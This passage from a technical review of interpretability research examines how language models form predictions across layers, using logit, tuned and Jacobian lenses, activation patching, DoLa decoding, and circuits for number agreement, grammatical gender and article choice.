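The logit lens doesn't show this pattern. In the early layers, most of its top tokens come from outside the thousand most common. The paper attributes this to the logit lens's known failure at that depth, which is reasonable, but the tuned lens could show the pattern even if early states held no information about the next token. In that case, the best a trained lens could do is output the model's average distribution on every prompt, and the top token of that distribution is a very common one. The lens's learned constant, which made most of the difference in Claude's early layers, is enough to produce this output.

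The paper checked the tuned lens for bias and found that it gives each token about the same average probability as the final layer does, but a lens that ignored the state and always output the average would pass this test perfectly. The paper also argues that a biased lens would favour common tokens at every layer, but its bias could matter less in later layers, where the states give it more information. The best check was to retrain the lens with the weight of "the" in the training loss cut by a factor of 1,000. "The" was still the second most frequent top token in early layers, so the result isn't just due to how often the lens saw that word in training. Removing the constant and repeating the analysis would be a more direct test. So far, the results show that early states contain little that a linear map can use to predict the next token. It's less clear that the model itself predicts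 "the" in those layers.

The paper concludes that easier words need fewer layers. When Pythia 6.9B or Llama 3 8B ends up predicting a determiner, that word first becomes the lens's top prediction at about layer 5 of 32 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives get there closer to layer 20. But if the lens starts with "the" on most prompts, it will be right early whenever the model ends with "the", even if nothing in the state favoured it. The paper found the same order when it recorded the last time a word became the top prediction. That doesn't remove the problem, because a chance match can also stay in place until the end.

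A default guess can't explain the paper's results on facts. When Pythia 6.9B correctly gives a three-token answer, such as "New York City", the first token becomes the top prediction at about layer 27, the second at about layer 20 and the third at about layer 12. "City" is not a common token overall, but it's easy to predict after "New York". One-token answers appear at about layer 15, much earlier than the first token of a longer answer. When the model recalls a wrong fact, this gap between one-token answers and the first token of longer ones disappears. The paper's hypothesis is that the first token of a wrong answer takes less computation to produce.

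According to the tuned lens, the valid answers to a multiple-choice question, such as the letters A to D, reach the top ranks within the first half of the model, and the model chooses between them later. The paper tested this without a lens by copying the state at the last position from a question about whether a text was positive or negative into a run on a question with lettered answers. When the state was copied at an early layer, the model still answered with a letter, but when it was copied at a later layer, the model answered "positive" or "negative". So the later layers no longer fetched the right kind of answer from the prompt. In three of the four models, this change came at about the layer the lens had indicated. In Llama 3 8B it didn't, partly because the lens kept showing "neutral", which wasn't an option.

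### The layer profile of Claude

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports a similar profile for Claude Sonnet 4.5, using the Jacobian lens. It samples 25 evenly spaced layers and gives their positions as percentages of the model's depth. The readouts are close to noise in roughly the first third of the model, show abstract content from about 38 to 92 percent, and shift to the next token in the last few layers.

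In one example, Gurnee and colleagues told Claude to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied a sentence about a painting that hung "crookedly". When they read the state at the fragment "ook", middle layers gave words such as "fruit", "thinking" and "orange", none of which belongs in the sentence. The last layers gave "edly", the rest of the word.

They also measured the profile over many texts:

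- The lens's accuracy at predicting the next token is near zero in most of the early layers. It starts to rise at about 38 percent, increases slowly through the middle, and jumps in the last few layers.
- The scores in the first third are spread out much as random scores would be. After that, a few tokens stand out.
- In the middle layers, the same token tends to stay at the top from one position to the next, as one would expect of a topic. In the last layers this mostly stops, because each position has its own next word.

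The late jump in accuracy is not reliable evidence of where Claude's next-token prediction forms, because a lens built to show concepts will show the next token only in late layers. Gurnee and colleagues add that the boundaries are more gradual in some models, and that sampling only 25 layers makes them look sharper than they are.

Within the middle band, results can appear in the order the calculation requires. For "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Claude Opus 4.5 has to compute 21, then 42, then 49. All three numbers start to rise in rank after the first third of the network. The number 21 becomes the top prediction at about 71 percent of the depth, 42 at roughly 79 percent, and the answer, 49, only in the final layers. Activation patching showed the same order at the same depths.

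### Two inputs in one embedding

The noise in the first third could just mean that the Jacobian lens doesn't work there. So Gurnee and colleagues looked for a change at the 38 percent mark without using a lens. They took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" followed by a country, and replaced the country's embedding with a mixture of two,

$$(1-\alpha)\,e_B + \alpha\,e_A .$$

With $\alpha = 0$ the model receives country B, with $\alpha = 1$ it receives country A, and in between it receives something that no real text contains. They ran 16 pairs of countries through 40 sentences. At each layer, they measured how far the state at that position had moved from the pure B state towards the pure A state:

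$$s_\ell(\alpha) = \frac{\big(h_\ell(\alpha)-h_\ell(0)\big)\cdot\big(h_\ell(1)-h_\ell(0)\big)}{\lVert h_\ell(1)-h_\ell(0)\rVert^2} .$$

In early layers, $s_\ell$ follows the proportion of country A in the input, so an input that is 30 percent country A gives a value of roughly 0.3. From about 38 percent of the depth, the value stays close to 0 or 1 and switches abruptly between them when the proportion crosses some threshold. Even with the most ambiguous mixtures, the state on any given prompt tends to end near one country or the other.

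The formula contains no unembedding matrix and nothing trained, so the result can't be an artifact of a lens. The switch is about as sharp at 38 percent depth as it is in later layers, although a series of nonlinear functions might be expected to sharpen such a mixture gradually. It also appears where the lens starts to give readable concepts. This is some of the better evidence for a real boundary between stages, but it concerns how the model identifies a word in its input and doesn't show when the model chooses the next word.

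### Do harder problems use more layers?

If the stages had fixed positions, easy and hard problems would go through the same stages at the same layers. Two studies from 2025 suggest that they do. Csordás, Manning and Potts found that the second half of a model adds much less to the residual stream than the first, and saw no sign that later layers combine the steps of a multi-step problem. Hu, Zhou and Zhang found no systematic link between difficulty and depth. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) cites both studies but objects that they averaged over all the tokens of an answer, and that the second defined difficulty loosely.

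Its own test uses short family stories. One says that Michael has a son, John, who has a sister, Elizabeth. It ends with "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's", and the next token should be "daughter". Each story chains together two to ten relations, with 100 stories of each length, and the answer is always one of 14 words. The models range from GPT-2 to the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4.

In every model, the logit lens gave family words a very high probability from about two-thirds of the way through the layers. In several of the larger models, including Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on short stories began to rise several layers before accuracy on long ones. Most smaller models showed no such difference, but they were bad at stories of every length.

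An earlier rise doesn't necessarily mean that fewer layers contributed. If the right answer wins by a wide margin on easy stories, it will overtake other answers at an earlier layer, even if the same layers contribute on easy and hard stories. The paper's patching experiments are more informative. They changed one relation in a story, for example from "brother" to "father", and restored the original state at one layer and position at a time. In longer stories, information about the changed word spread to other positions at earlier layers. It also reached the last position earlier on average, but this didn't hold in a set of stories with more varied relations. So to the extent that these models use more layers for longer stories, they seem to do so by starting earlier.

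Training can change the depth at which an answer becomes readable, so the architecture alone doesn't determine it. The paper fine-tuned GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories. When it trained only small matrices added to the attention blocks (a method called LoRA), the answer appeared at about the same depth for every story length. When it updated all the weights, the answer became readable much earlier, though later for long stories than for short ones. These fully fine-tuned models no longer worked as general language models, and they did worse on stories longer than those in training. The paper suggests that the need to handle ordinary text limits which layers a model can use for a hard problem.

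In almost all the pretrained models, the probability of the family words fell again in the last layers. Phi-4-Reasoning was the most extreme case. On ten-relation stories, the logit lens gave the right answer up to 50 percent of the time at intermediate layers, but the model's output was right only 10 percent of the time. Its top token was often a row of underscores. The paper suggests that this may be because the prompts didn't use a chat format.

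### A right answer that disappears

A drop like this suggests that a model can compute the right answer and then discard it. Datta and colleagues claim that this happens when models count letters. They tested Llama, Qwen and Gemma models of 2 to 9 billion parameters on prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The correct answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, and most models did little better than the 33 percent expected from chance. The base Qwen and Gemma models nearly always answered 1, while the Llama models spread their answers almost evenly.

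Probes did much better, recovering the count at the word's last token with more than 80 percent accuracy at most layers, on words they had not been trained on. In Qwen2.5-3B, they did worse at the end of the prompt, where the model has to answer, so some of the information may never reach that position. Still, the probes could often recover the count even when the model's answer was wrong.

Datta and colleagues then used the logit lens to track the difference across layers when the probability of the correct answer is subtracted from that of the model's answer. The last layer widened this gap by about 30 percentage points in Qwen2.5-3B and about 7 in Llama-3.2-3B. The last two MLPs and the last attention block caused most of the widening in Qwen, and the last MLP caused nearly all of it in Llama. The researchers call these components a "negative circuit" that suppresses the correct count,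 and they found the same pattern in larger and instruction-tuned models.

The probes are good evidence that the count is in the model's states, but the evidence for suppression is weaker. These curves include only prompts on which the model was wrong. On such prompts the final gap must be positive, so if it starts near zero, it has to grow at some layer. A gap between probabilities also tends to grow late because both answers become more probable. A last layer that raises "1" on every prompt may just be adding a preference for a common answer, regardless of the correct count. One could check whether the layer raises "1" by the same amount when 1 is correct.

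Datta and colleagues' patching experiments avoid the problem with probabilities by using logit differences. One attention head in Qwen's last layer lowered the score of the correct answer by 10 to 15 percent of the gap between the original and the altered prompt, which is a modest effect. They did not test whether removing the suppressing components makes the models count better, which would be the most convincing result.

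### Choosing a script late

The choice of script is a clearer example of a late decision. Hindi, for example, can be written in Devanagari or Latin letters, so a model has to choose a script as well as a word. Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026), in *The Latin Substrate*, asked Llama-2-13B to write the Malayalam word for "tiger" in Devanagari. Between layers 20 and 40, the logit lens showed "ka", "adu" and "va", pieces of the word in Latin letters, before the Devanagari letters appeared. In Llama-3.1-8B, Latin pieces also appeared in the upper layers for all five target scripts.

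Latin tokens in the lens output don't necessarily mean that the model spells the word in Latin letters first and then converts it. A lens can show only tokens in the vocabulary, and Llama 3 models split Devanagari letters into fragments that mean little alone. A state that represents the sound "ka" may score highest for the Latin token because no other single token fits that sound.

Gurgurov and colleagues also found components that influence the choice of script. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on Hindi sentences, each written once in Devanagari and once in Latin script, and copied the output of one attention head at a time from the Devanagari run into the Latin run. They measured how much this changed the log-odds that the next token would begin with a Devanagari letter rather than a Latin one. Five heads, in layers 20 to 30 of 32, had the largest effects. Copying the outputs of all five switched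 the generated text to Devanagari 36 percent of the time when done only for the first generated token, and every time when done at every token. Copying the outputs of five random heads had no such effect.

In the opposite direction there was no comparable group, only small effects from many heads. Latin script may be something like a default that the five heads override. The experiment shows that the model can still change scripts late in the network. The script of the prompt is visible from the first layer, but only late layers use that information at the position where the model writes the next token.

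### How much carries over to other models

DoLa, a decoding method built on the logit lens, depends on one of these patterns holding in general. Its premise is that factual knowledge enters the prediction gradually, so that tokens whose probability grows in the later layers are more likely to be true. At each step, it finds the earlier layer $P$ whose readout differs most from the final output and scores each plausible token $w$ by

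$$F(w) = \log\frac{q_L(w)}{q_P(w)} ,$$

where $q_L$ is the final distribution and $q_P$ the earlier one. If $\Delta_L$ and $\Delta_P$ are the logit differences between a true and a false answer at those two layers, DoLa ranks the true one higher when $\Delta_L - \Delta_P$ is positive. To correct a mistake, it therefore needs an early layer that favours the false answer even more strongly than the final layer does. With $\Delta_L = -1$ and $\Delta_P = -3$, the true answer wins by 2. If the early layer has no preference, DoLa changes nothing.

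The original tests of DoLa used only the first generation of Llama models. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested it on ten models from seven families. One TruthfulQA score measures how much probability a model gives to the true answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. DoLa raised this score from 0.41 to 0.52 for the first Llama 7B and from 0.37 to 0.52 for Pythia 6.9B. It made almost no difference for Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and OLMo, and it lowered the score of Qwen 2 72B from 0.63 to 0.46. On a second benchmark, only the first Llama improved by more than about a point, and Pythia got worse.

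Da Silva and colleagues explain the failure by plotting the probabilities of true and false answers at each layer. In the models they plotted, both probabilities stay low until they rise sharply at the same layer, so they argue that earlier layers offer little to compare with. These curves are weaker evidence than the benchmark scores because they show probabilities, and one answer may have been ahead of the other long before both probabilities were large enough to see on the plot. Plotting the difference between the two answers' logits would show whether that happened.

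The depth at which answers appear also varies between model families. In the family stories, answers became readable with the logit lens earliest in Phi-4 and latest in the Qwen2.5 models, and the Pythia curves rose and fell more than once. Da Silva and colleagues found no clear pattern linking these differences to the number of layers, the vocabulary size or other features of the architecture. They also suspected a second phase of pretraining, which many recent models go through, but OLMo already showed the late, sharp rise after 100 billion tokens, very early in its training.

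Gemma 2 9B was the exception among the models Da Silva and colleagues tested. Its top token has a probability of nearly 1 in the early layers, which in other models would suggest that the prediction forms almost immediately. They point out that this model was trained to imitate a larger one. A simpler explanation may be that their formula for the logit lens leaves out the final normalization. If their code does too, the lens will greatly overstate the top token's probability in any model whose early states contain large values.

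## Gender and number agreement with an earlier word

The French sentence "La table est verte" ("The table is green") has "verte" rather than "vert" because "table" is feminine. The noun is already in the text when a model predicts the adjective, so the model only has to identify the noun's gender and bring that information to the position where it makes the prediction. (An article usually comes before its noun, so choosing one is a different problem.) Several studies have traced this process for singular and plural verbs, but there is much less evidence on grammatical gender.

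### Noun classes and the gender of people

Grammatical gender sorts a language's nouns into classes that determine the form of other words, such as articles and adjectives. According to *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024), about half of the world's languages have it. *Grammatical Gender, Neo-Whorfianism, and Word Embeddings* (2019) reports that English and Mandarin give no gender to nouns for inanimate things, while some Bantu languages have tens of noun classes. French and Spanish nouns are masculine or feminine, and German nouns can also be neuter. The gender of nouns for inanimate things is largely arbitrary. For example, the word for "key" is masculine in German ("der Schlüssel") and feminine in Spanish ("la llave").

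The English pronoun "she" usually reflects a person's gender rather than a noun's grammatical gender, which English lacks. In *GKnow*, Veloso and Schütze (2026) distinguish nouns whose meaning includes a gender, such as "sister", from nouns with only a stereotypical gender, such as "nurse". English has both kinds. In French, a noun's grammatical gender can differ from the gender of the person it refers to. "Personne" is feminine even when the person is a man, and an adjective that agrees with it is feminine too.

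Number is easier to learn than grammatical gender because a noun is normally singular or plural depending on how many things it refers to, and its spelling often shows which it is, as in "executives". Sukumaran, Houghton and Kazanina (2024) point out in *Investigating grammatical abstraction in language models using few-shot learning* that the gender of a French noun is mostly idiosyncratic. A model therefore has to learn much of it noun by noun.

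### The steps of agreement on a layer curve

Sukumaran and colleagues illustrate agreement with "La table près des lits est verte" ("The table near the beds is green"). The adjective has to agree with "table", although the masculine plural "lits" is closer. To predict "verte" after "est", a model has to

1. recognize at "table" that the noun is feminine and singular;
2. use attention to copy this information to "est", without mixing in the gender of "lits";
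3. raise the logit of "verte" relative to "vert".

Suppose we plot the logit of "verte" minus the logit of "vert" at "est" for each layer. Recognizing the noun's gender doesn't change this curve, because it happens at another token position. Copying the gender to "est" may not change it either. Let $d$ be the direction in the residual stream that separates "verte" from "vert" in the unembedding matrix, and let $g$ be the vector that the attention head adds. If $d \cdot g = 0$, the logit lens gives the same difference as before, even though the state now contains the gender. The curve rises when a later MLP detects $g$ and adds a vector that points along $d$. For example, if a model recognized the gender at layer 2, copied it at layer 12 and converted it at layer 14, the curve would be flat until layer 14. If $g$ pointed partly along $d$, the curve would rise slightly at layer 12 and more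 at layer 14.

This sentence is a flawed test because "La" is also feminine. A model that matched the adjective to the article rather than the noun would produce the same curve. Starting with "Chaque table" ("Each table") avoids this, since "chaque" has only one form. Another problem arises if the model splits "verte" into "vert" and "e", because both adjectives then begin with the same token and the choice comes one position later.

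### Number agreement in Gemma

The most detailed account of these steps concerns verbs. In *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024) studied Gemma 2B, a Google model with 18 layers, numbered 0 to 17. They used pairs of prompts such as "The executive that embarrassed the manager", which should continue with "has", and "The executives that embarrassed the manager", which should continue with "have". They patched states from the singular prompt into the run on the plural prompt and measured the change in the logit difference between "has" and "have".

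Replacing the state in an early layer at the noun's position strongly shifted the verb towards the new number. At the last position, the important change came at layer 13, where the attention block brought in the number. By the middle layers, the states at "that" and "embarrassed" also contained information about the subject.

One head, L13H7 (head 7 in layer 13), had the largest effect. Its outputs on singular and plural prompts differ mainly along a single direction. Neuron 2069 in the same layer's MLP receives this signal. Neurons in Gemma's MLPs can take negative as well as positive values, so the same neuron can push in opposite directions. The head's input to this neuron is positive for a plural subject, which raises "are" and "were", and negative for a singular subject, which raises "is", "has" and "was". The neuron's negative values also raise a few plural verbs in other languages,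 such as the Spanish "continúan", so it doesn't separate singular from plural perfectly.

The MLPs of layers 13 to 16 contributed most of the direct effect on the logit difference, and the attention blocks of layers 13 and 17 contributed some. The logit of "has" minus that of "have" at the last position should therefore stay fairly flat through layer 12 and then rise, although grammatical number is available at the noun from the earliest layers. In layer 17, one head increases the logit difference in favour of the correct verb, and another, L17H7, reduces it.

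For Spanish, Ferrando and Costa-jussà used pairs such as "El ingeniero que ayudó al cantante" and "Los ingenieros que ayudaron al cantante" ("The engineer/engineers who helped the singer"). Patching gave much the same results, with the same three heads in layers 13 and 17. But the article and the verb in the relative clause also change with number, so the Spanish prompts show less clearly that the signal comes from the noun.

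To test whether English and Spanish share the number signal, researchers took the main direction of attention head L13H7's output on English prompts and added it to the head's output on Spanish prompts. This switched the predicted verb from singular to plural, and subtracting the direction did the reverse. The other top tokens mostly stayed the same, so the intervention hadn't simply disrupted the model. This is strong evidence that later components read the same number signal in both languages. The languages differ more in the final step, where the layer 17 MLP contributes notably more in Spanish, partly through neurons that handle languages other than English.

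Ferrando and Costa-jussà found a similar head in two related models, L22H6 in Gemma 7B and L19H3 in Gemma 2 2B. In Gemma 2 2B, the English direction fully reversed the Spanish preference only for plural subjects. All three models belong to the Gemma family, so these results alone don't show whether other families depend on a single head in this way.

### Number detectors and verb-form promoters

A head or neuron often does several unrelated things. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) therefore looked for smaller units in Pythia-70M, a six-layer model. They trained sparse autoencoders, which approximate a state as a sum of a few vectors, called features, from a large learned set. Ideally, each feature stands for something recognizable, such as "plural noun".

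Marks and colleagues estimated how much the preference for one verb form over the other would change if a feature took its value from a prompt with the opposite number. They kept the features with the largest effects and interpreted them by hand. For prompts such as "The athlete that the managers like", which calls for "does" rather than "do", they found this sequence:

- at "athlete", features in the early layers detect the number of the noun;
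- at the next word, other features detect the start of a relative clause;
- at the last word of the clause, attention brings in the number of the subject;
- in the later layers, features promote singular or plural verb forms.

The circuit for prompts such as "The secretaries near the cars" shares more than 85 percent of its features with this one, so the model treats the two kinds of interruption mostly the same way.

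To measure how much of the behaviour a circuit $C$ explains, Marks and colleagues replaced everything outside it with average values and computed

$$\frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)} ,$$

where $m$ is the average preference for the correct verb, $M$ is the full model and $\emptyset$ is the model with everything averaged. If the full model prefers the correct verb by 3 and the averaged model has no preference, a circuit that gives 1.5 scores 0.5. Circuits of fewer than 100 features and error terms typically explained most of the behaviour, whereas it took about 1,500 ordinary neurons to explain half. The circuit that they interpreted for relative clauses was less complete. It had 86 nodes and scored 0.21, so the sequence above accounts for only about a fifth of the preference. They also left the first two layers out of this test, because features there tend to respond to specific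 words and wouldn't carry over to new nouns. The test therefore says little about how the model recognizes a noun's number in the first place.

In both Gemma and Pythia, words between the subject and the verb seem to help carry number information to the verb. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) had tested this more directly in BERT. Blocking attention from the verb's position to the subject reduced accuracy on number agreement by only about 10 percent, while blocking attention to the subject from every position reduced it much more. Some of the number information must therefore reach the verb through other words.

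### How far the pattern extends to other languages

Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, studied agreement in four models with 1 to 3.4 billion parameters, across 15 languages in total. At every layer and position in a prompt such as "The man near the cabinet", they trained a single direction $a$ of length 1 to control the choice between "is" and "are". If $b$ is the original state and $s$ is the state from the prompt with "men", the intervention gives

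$$b + \big((s-b)\cdot a\big)\,a .$$

The state keeps everything except its component along $a$, which now has the value from the other prompt.

The interventions worked at the noun in early layers, at the words in between in middle layers, and at the last position in late layers. This route matches the one in Gemma 2B, although these models belong to other families. A direction trained in one language also worked in others, more strongly when the languages had similar syntax. To check whether a trained direction just made the words it saw in training more likely, Boguraev and colleagues paired the same contexts with unrelated words, and the effect was significantly smaller. These tests locate the information but don't identify the attention heads that move it.

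Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, looked for the heads in 29 languages and five model families. Their prompts ask for the conjugation of a verb in the present tense and end with a pronoun, as in a grammar exercise. They patched one head at a time and measured

$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{corrupted}}}{\Delta_{\text{clean}} - \Delta_{\text{corrupted}}} ,$$

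where $\Delta$ is the logit of the correct ending minus that of its rival. If $\Delta$ is 3 on the clean prompt and −2 on the corrupted one, a head that brings it from −2 to 0 scores 0.4.

Languages that conjugate their verbs tended to depend on the same heads, and these heads also had similar attention patterns. The similarity was lower when Gidi and colleagues measured only the rise in the correct ending's logit, which can include changes unrelated to the choice of ending. English was an intermediate case, resembling the conjugating languages more in the third person singular, where the verb takes an "-s". One weakness is that the main comparison ignores the sign of each head's effect, so a head that helps in Spanish and hurts in Italian would count as similar.

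### Few layer studies of grammatical gender

None of these experiments tests noun class. To study gender, Boguraev and colleagues use prompts such as "Mary lied because", where "she" reflects the gender associated with the name.

Few studies follow grammatical gender through the layers of a language model. *GRUFF* (2026) found that models almost always choose German pronouns that match the grammatical gender of the noun, but it measured outputs, not internal states. *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts* (2026) studied gender directions for Spanish and French in the final layer only and recommends studying other layers in future work. *Multilingual Pretraining for Pixel Language Models* (2025) plots the results of a gender probe by layer in several languages, but its models read text as images. None of these papers plots the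 difference in score between "verte" and "vert", or between a similar pair in Spanish, German or Italian, at each layer.

The number results suggest what such a curve might look like but can't replace it. The model may need only the "-s" on a noun to recognize a plural, but it must have stored the gender of "table".

Sukumaran and colleagues provide evidence on where a model might store a noun's gender. They trained a 12-layer transformer and an LSTM, an older type of network, on 80 million words of French Wikipedia. They then invented nouns by averaging the embeddings of two similar nouns with opposite genders, such as "bague" ("ring", feminine) and "bracelet" (masculine). They gave the models one to ten sentences that revealed the new noun's gender, such as "j'ai vu la" ("I saw the") followed by the noun, and used these to update only the embeddings, in a single training step.

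Both models could then choose between "vert" and "verte" after the new noun, even though the training sentences contained articles but no adjectives. They did better on masculine nouns than on feminine ones, even after ten examples. Their success with adjectives suggests that a noun's embedding can carry its gender before the first layer runs, and that the layers can already use it for several kinds of agreement.

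The evidence isn't conclusive. The models used the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so the update also changed the output scores. In the transformer, the update also changed the embedding of the masculine article "le", even when that word wasn't in the training sentences. Some of the learning may therefore have come from changes to related words rather than to the noun.

### German articles: rule or association

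A model could also choose the right form without a general notion of gender, by remembering which words go together. Drechsel, Bytyqi and Herbold (2026), in *Understanding or Memorizing?*, tested this on the German words for "the". The form depends on the noun's gender and on its case, which reflects its role in the sentence. In the singular there are twelve combinations but only six forms:

| | Nominative | Accusative | Dative | Genitive |
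|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine | der | den | dem | des |
| Neuter | das | das | dem | des |
| Feminine | die | die | der | der |

The German article "der" marks a masculine subject but also a feminine noun in the dative or genitive. If a model uses gender and case to choose the article, changing how it treats feminine genitives shouldn't affect how it treats masculine subjects. If it has only learned which contexts "der" occurs in, the change may affect masculine subjects too.

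Drechsel and colleagues masked an article in a sentence and had the model fill it in, with the noun visible to its right. For models that normally read only from left to right, they added a small classifier that uses the text on both sides. They computed how the weights would have to change to make a different article more likely, and trained a small network to compress these changes into one direction for each pair of combinations. They then added a multiple of that direction to the model's weights, small enough to preserve at least 99 percent of the model's performance on text without articles.

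In GermanBERT, one such update was learned from the contrast between feminine accusatives ("die") and feminine genitives ("der"). It raised the probability of "die" by 1.85 percentage points for feminine genitives, but also by 1.40 points for feminine datives and 0.66 points for masculine subjects, although "die" is never correct with a singular masculine noun. The rise was 0.18 points in sentences without articles. Other updates and models showed similar spillover, mixed with changes that followed gender or case. LLaMA, the largest of the six models, did not show one of the clearest spillover effects.

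Drechsel and colleagues also compared the 1,000 weights that each update changed most. For updates that exchange the same two articles in different combinations, the greatest overlap was at least 75 percent on average. In a control group of updates with different articles, it was 38.9 percent. They conclude that the models rely at least partly on memorized associations.

But a model with a perfect rule might give similar results. After working out "feminine, genitive", it would still need a final step to produce "der", and that step could use the same weights in every combination that calls for "der". An update to those weights would spread to masculine subjects and overlap heavily with other updates between "der" and "die". The method did train on examples from the other combinations, with a target of no change, so it learned when to produce no update. But this training didn't penalize an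 update for affecting those combinations. The results are therefore stronger evidence against separate weights for each combination than against a rule.

The effects are also small, mostly under one percentage point. The software that labelled gender and case was right on 82 percent of a hand-checked sample, though Drechsel and colleagues found no sign that labelling errors caused the pattern. Because the updates change weights throughout the model, we can't tell from the study at which layer the choice of article appears.

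### When grammatical form follows a person's gender

Translation from English combines both kinds of gender. If an English sentence refers to a housekeeper as "she", an Italian translation needs a feminine article, and the gender comes from the pronoun rather than from a fixed noun class. Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026), in *From Gender Priors to Contextual Disambiguation in MT*, studied this in three translation models with 7 or 9 billion parameters. They ranked attention heads by how strongly they attend to the English pronoun while the model writes the noun phrase. They then zeroed the outputs of up to 20 of these heads when the model wrote an Italian, French or Spanish article.

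This disrupted feminine articles but left masculine ones largely intact. When the English sentence gives no gender, all three models produce masculine forms more often. About nine in ten such translations are masculine in TowerPlus, the most accurate model. Manna and colleagues therefore suggest that the heads correct a masculine default when the context calls for a feminine form.

Their measure could exaggerate the asymmetry, because it is a probability. Suppose the two articles are the only candidates and the heads add 2 to the correct article's logit in either case. If the masculine article leads by 6 logits before the ablation, its probability falls only from 0.998 to 0.982. If the feminine article leads by 1, its probability falls from 0.73 to 0.27. A plot of logit differences would show whether the heads contribute more to feminine forms or whether masculine forms just start with a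 larger lead.

### English pronouns

Most work on gender circuits concerns English pronouns. A small 2026 experiment on GPT-2 Small shows how hard it can be to tell what an attention head contributes. It used 20 prompts with gendered names, such as "Alice gave Bob the book because", and counted the subject's pronoun, here "she", as correct. On average, the correct pronoun's logit was 0.107 higher than the other pronoun's, making it about 11 percent more probable.

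The experiment swapped the names to make corrupted prompts and patched each attention head's output from the original run into the corrupted one. It picked out five heads and then used direct logit attribution to measure what each adds directly to the correct pronoun's lead:

| Head | Patching score | Direct attribution |
|---|---|---|
| L4H11 | −0.098 | +0.656 |
| L7H1 | −0.100 | +0.086 |
| L7H3 | −0.061 | −0.790 |
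| L8H3 | −0.026 | −0.010 |
| L9H5 | −0.073 | −0.539 |

In the experiment, the most negative patching scores count as the most important and are interpreted as evidence that a head helps restore the correct preference. However, heads L7H3 and L9H5 push directly towards the wrong pronoun, while L4H11 pushes towards the right one.

Setting L7H3 and L9H5 to zero would have raised the correct pronoun's lead by about 1.3 if only their direct effects mattered, but the lead fell from 0.107 to 0.023. Setting all five heads to zero lowered it to −0.038, so the wrong pronoun scored slightly higher.

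Attribution leaves out a head's influence through later layers, so a head that directly subtracts 0.8 can still help if it causes a later head to add 0.9. The experiment suggests that L7H3 and L9H5 help in a similar way, by suppressing a competing signal, but it didn't trace their effects through later components.

Another possible, more mundane explanation is that the calculation may have left out the divisor from the final normalization. The attributions are described as each head's output multiplied by the unembedding matrix, with no mention of normalization. Without the divisor, they would be too large to compare with the logit differences, though their signs would usually stay the same.

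A constant bias could also make patching and attribution disagree. Suppose a head always favours "he", by 1.0 when Alice is the subject and by 1.2 when Bob is. Its attribution on the Alice prompt is −1.0, because it pushes towards the wrong pronoun. But patching its output from the Alice prompt into the Bob prompt moves the preference 0.2 towards "she", because patching measures only the difference between the runs. If "she" was correct in most of the 20 prompts, the head's average attribution would be negative. Splitting the results by correct pronoun would test this. However, a constant bias towards "he" can't explain why zeroing the heads reduced the correct pronoun's lead.

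The sign of the patching scores is a problem. Copying a helpful head's output into a corrupted run should normally raise the correct pronoun's lead. If a negative score means the lead fell, patching and attribution agree about L7H3 and L9H5 but disagree about L4H11.

The prompts are also a weakness, because English grammar doesn't determine which pronoun comes next. After "Alice gave Bob the book because", the sentence could continue with "she had finished it" or "he needed it". A preference for the pronoun that matches the subject is therefore a tendency rather than grammatical agreement of the kind French requires between "table" and "verte".

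Another 20 prompts stated the gender outright, as in "Alex, who is female, gave Jordan the book because". On these prompts, setting the same five heads to zero raised the preference for the correct pronoun by 0.067. Removing the heads that patching had picked out on the new prompts did not weaken the preference either. The model may therefore handle names and explicit statements differently. But the reported average before ablation is 0.574, whereas the ablation figures imply a starting value of 0.291, so the numbers for this condition need checking.

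A single head can also have several separate effects. *Beyond Components* (Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, 2025) splits the matrices of each head and MLP into perpendicular directions. Some of these directions consistently raise or lower "he" or "she", and strengthening or weakening one can change the pronoun the model predicts. The attribution of a whole head sums the effects of all its directions, so a negative total could hide a direction that favours the correct pronoun.

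Pronoun circuits often respond to social associations. Veloso and Schütze compared circuits in Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-7B for prompts such as "The sister is nice, isn't" and "The nurse is nice, isn't". The circuits for factual and stereotypical gender overlapped heavily, and each recovered most of the other's behaviour. Ablating the neurons most important for stereotypes also made the models much worse at predicting the right gender for words like "sister". A French model has no comparable stereotype for "table", so a layer-by-layer curve of the score for "she" minus the score for "he" is a poor guide to the layer where "verte" overtakes "vert".

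## Choosing "a" or "an", "el" or "la", before the noun is written

An article usually comes before its noun, so a model has to choose the article's form before it has written the word that determines it. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the next token should be "an" if "accountant" follows and "a" if "bookkeeper" follows. To make this choice, the model needs some representation of a word it hasn't produced yet, whereas agreement with an earlier word, as between "table" and "verte", only requires finding information that is already in the text.

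It doesn't have to settle on one noun, though. Let $p(w)$ be the probability that the word $w$ comes right after the article. A perfect predictor would have the logit difference

$$\log\frac{p_{\text{an}}}{p_{\text{a}}} = \log\frac{\sum_{w \in V} p(w)}{\sum_{w \in C} p(w)} ,$$

where $V$ contains the words that start with a vowel sound and $C$ all the others. Suppose "bookkeeper" has a probability of 0.4, "accountant" 0.35 and "auditor" 0.25. Then "an" should be 1.5 times as probable as "a", even though the likeliest single noun takes "a".

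In English, the word after "a" or "an" may also be an adjective, as in "an experienced bookkeeper". In Spanish, "el" or "la" mostly depends on the noun's gender, even when an adjective comes before the noun, so the model needs information about the gender of the noun it is about to write.

A model can do well by always choosing "a", without representing the noun that follows, because "a" is much more common than "an". A correct "a" is therefore weak evidence that the model has represented the noun, and most of the useful evidence comes from prompts that call for "an".

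### The "an" neuron in GPT-2

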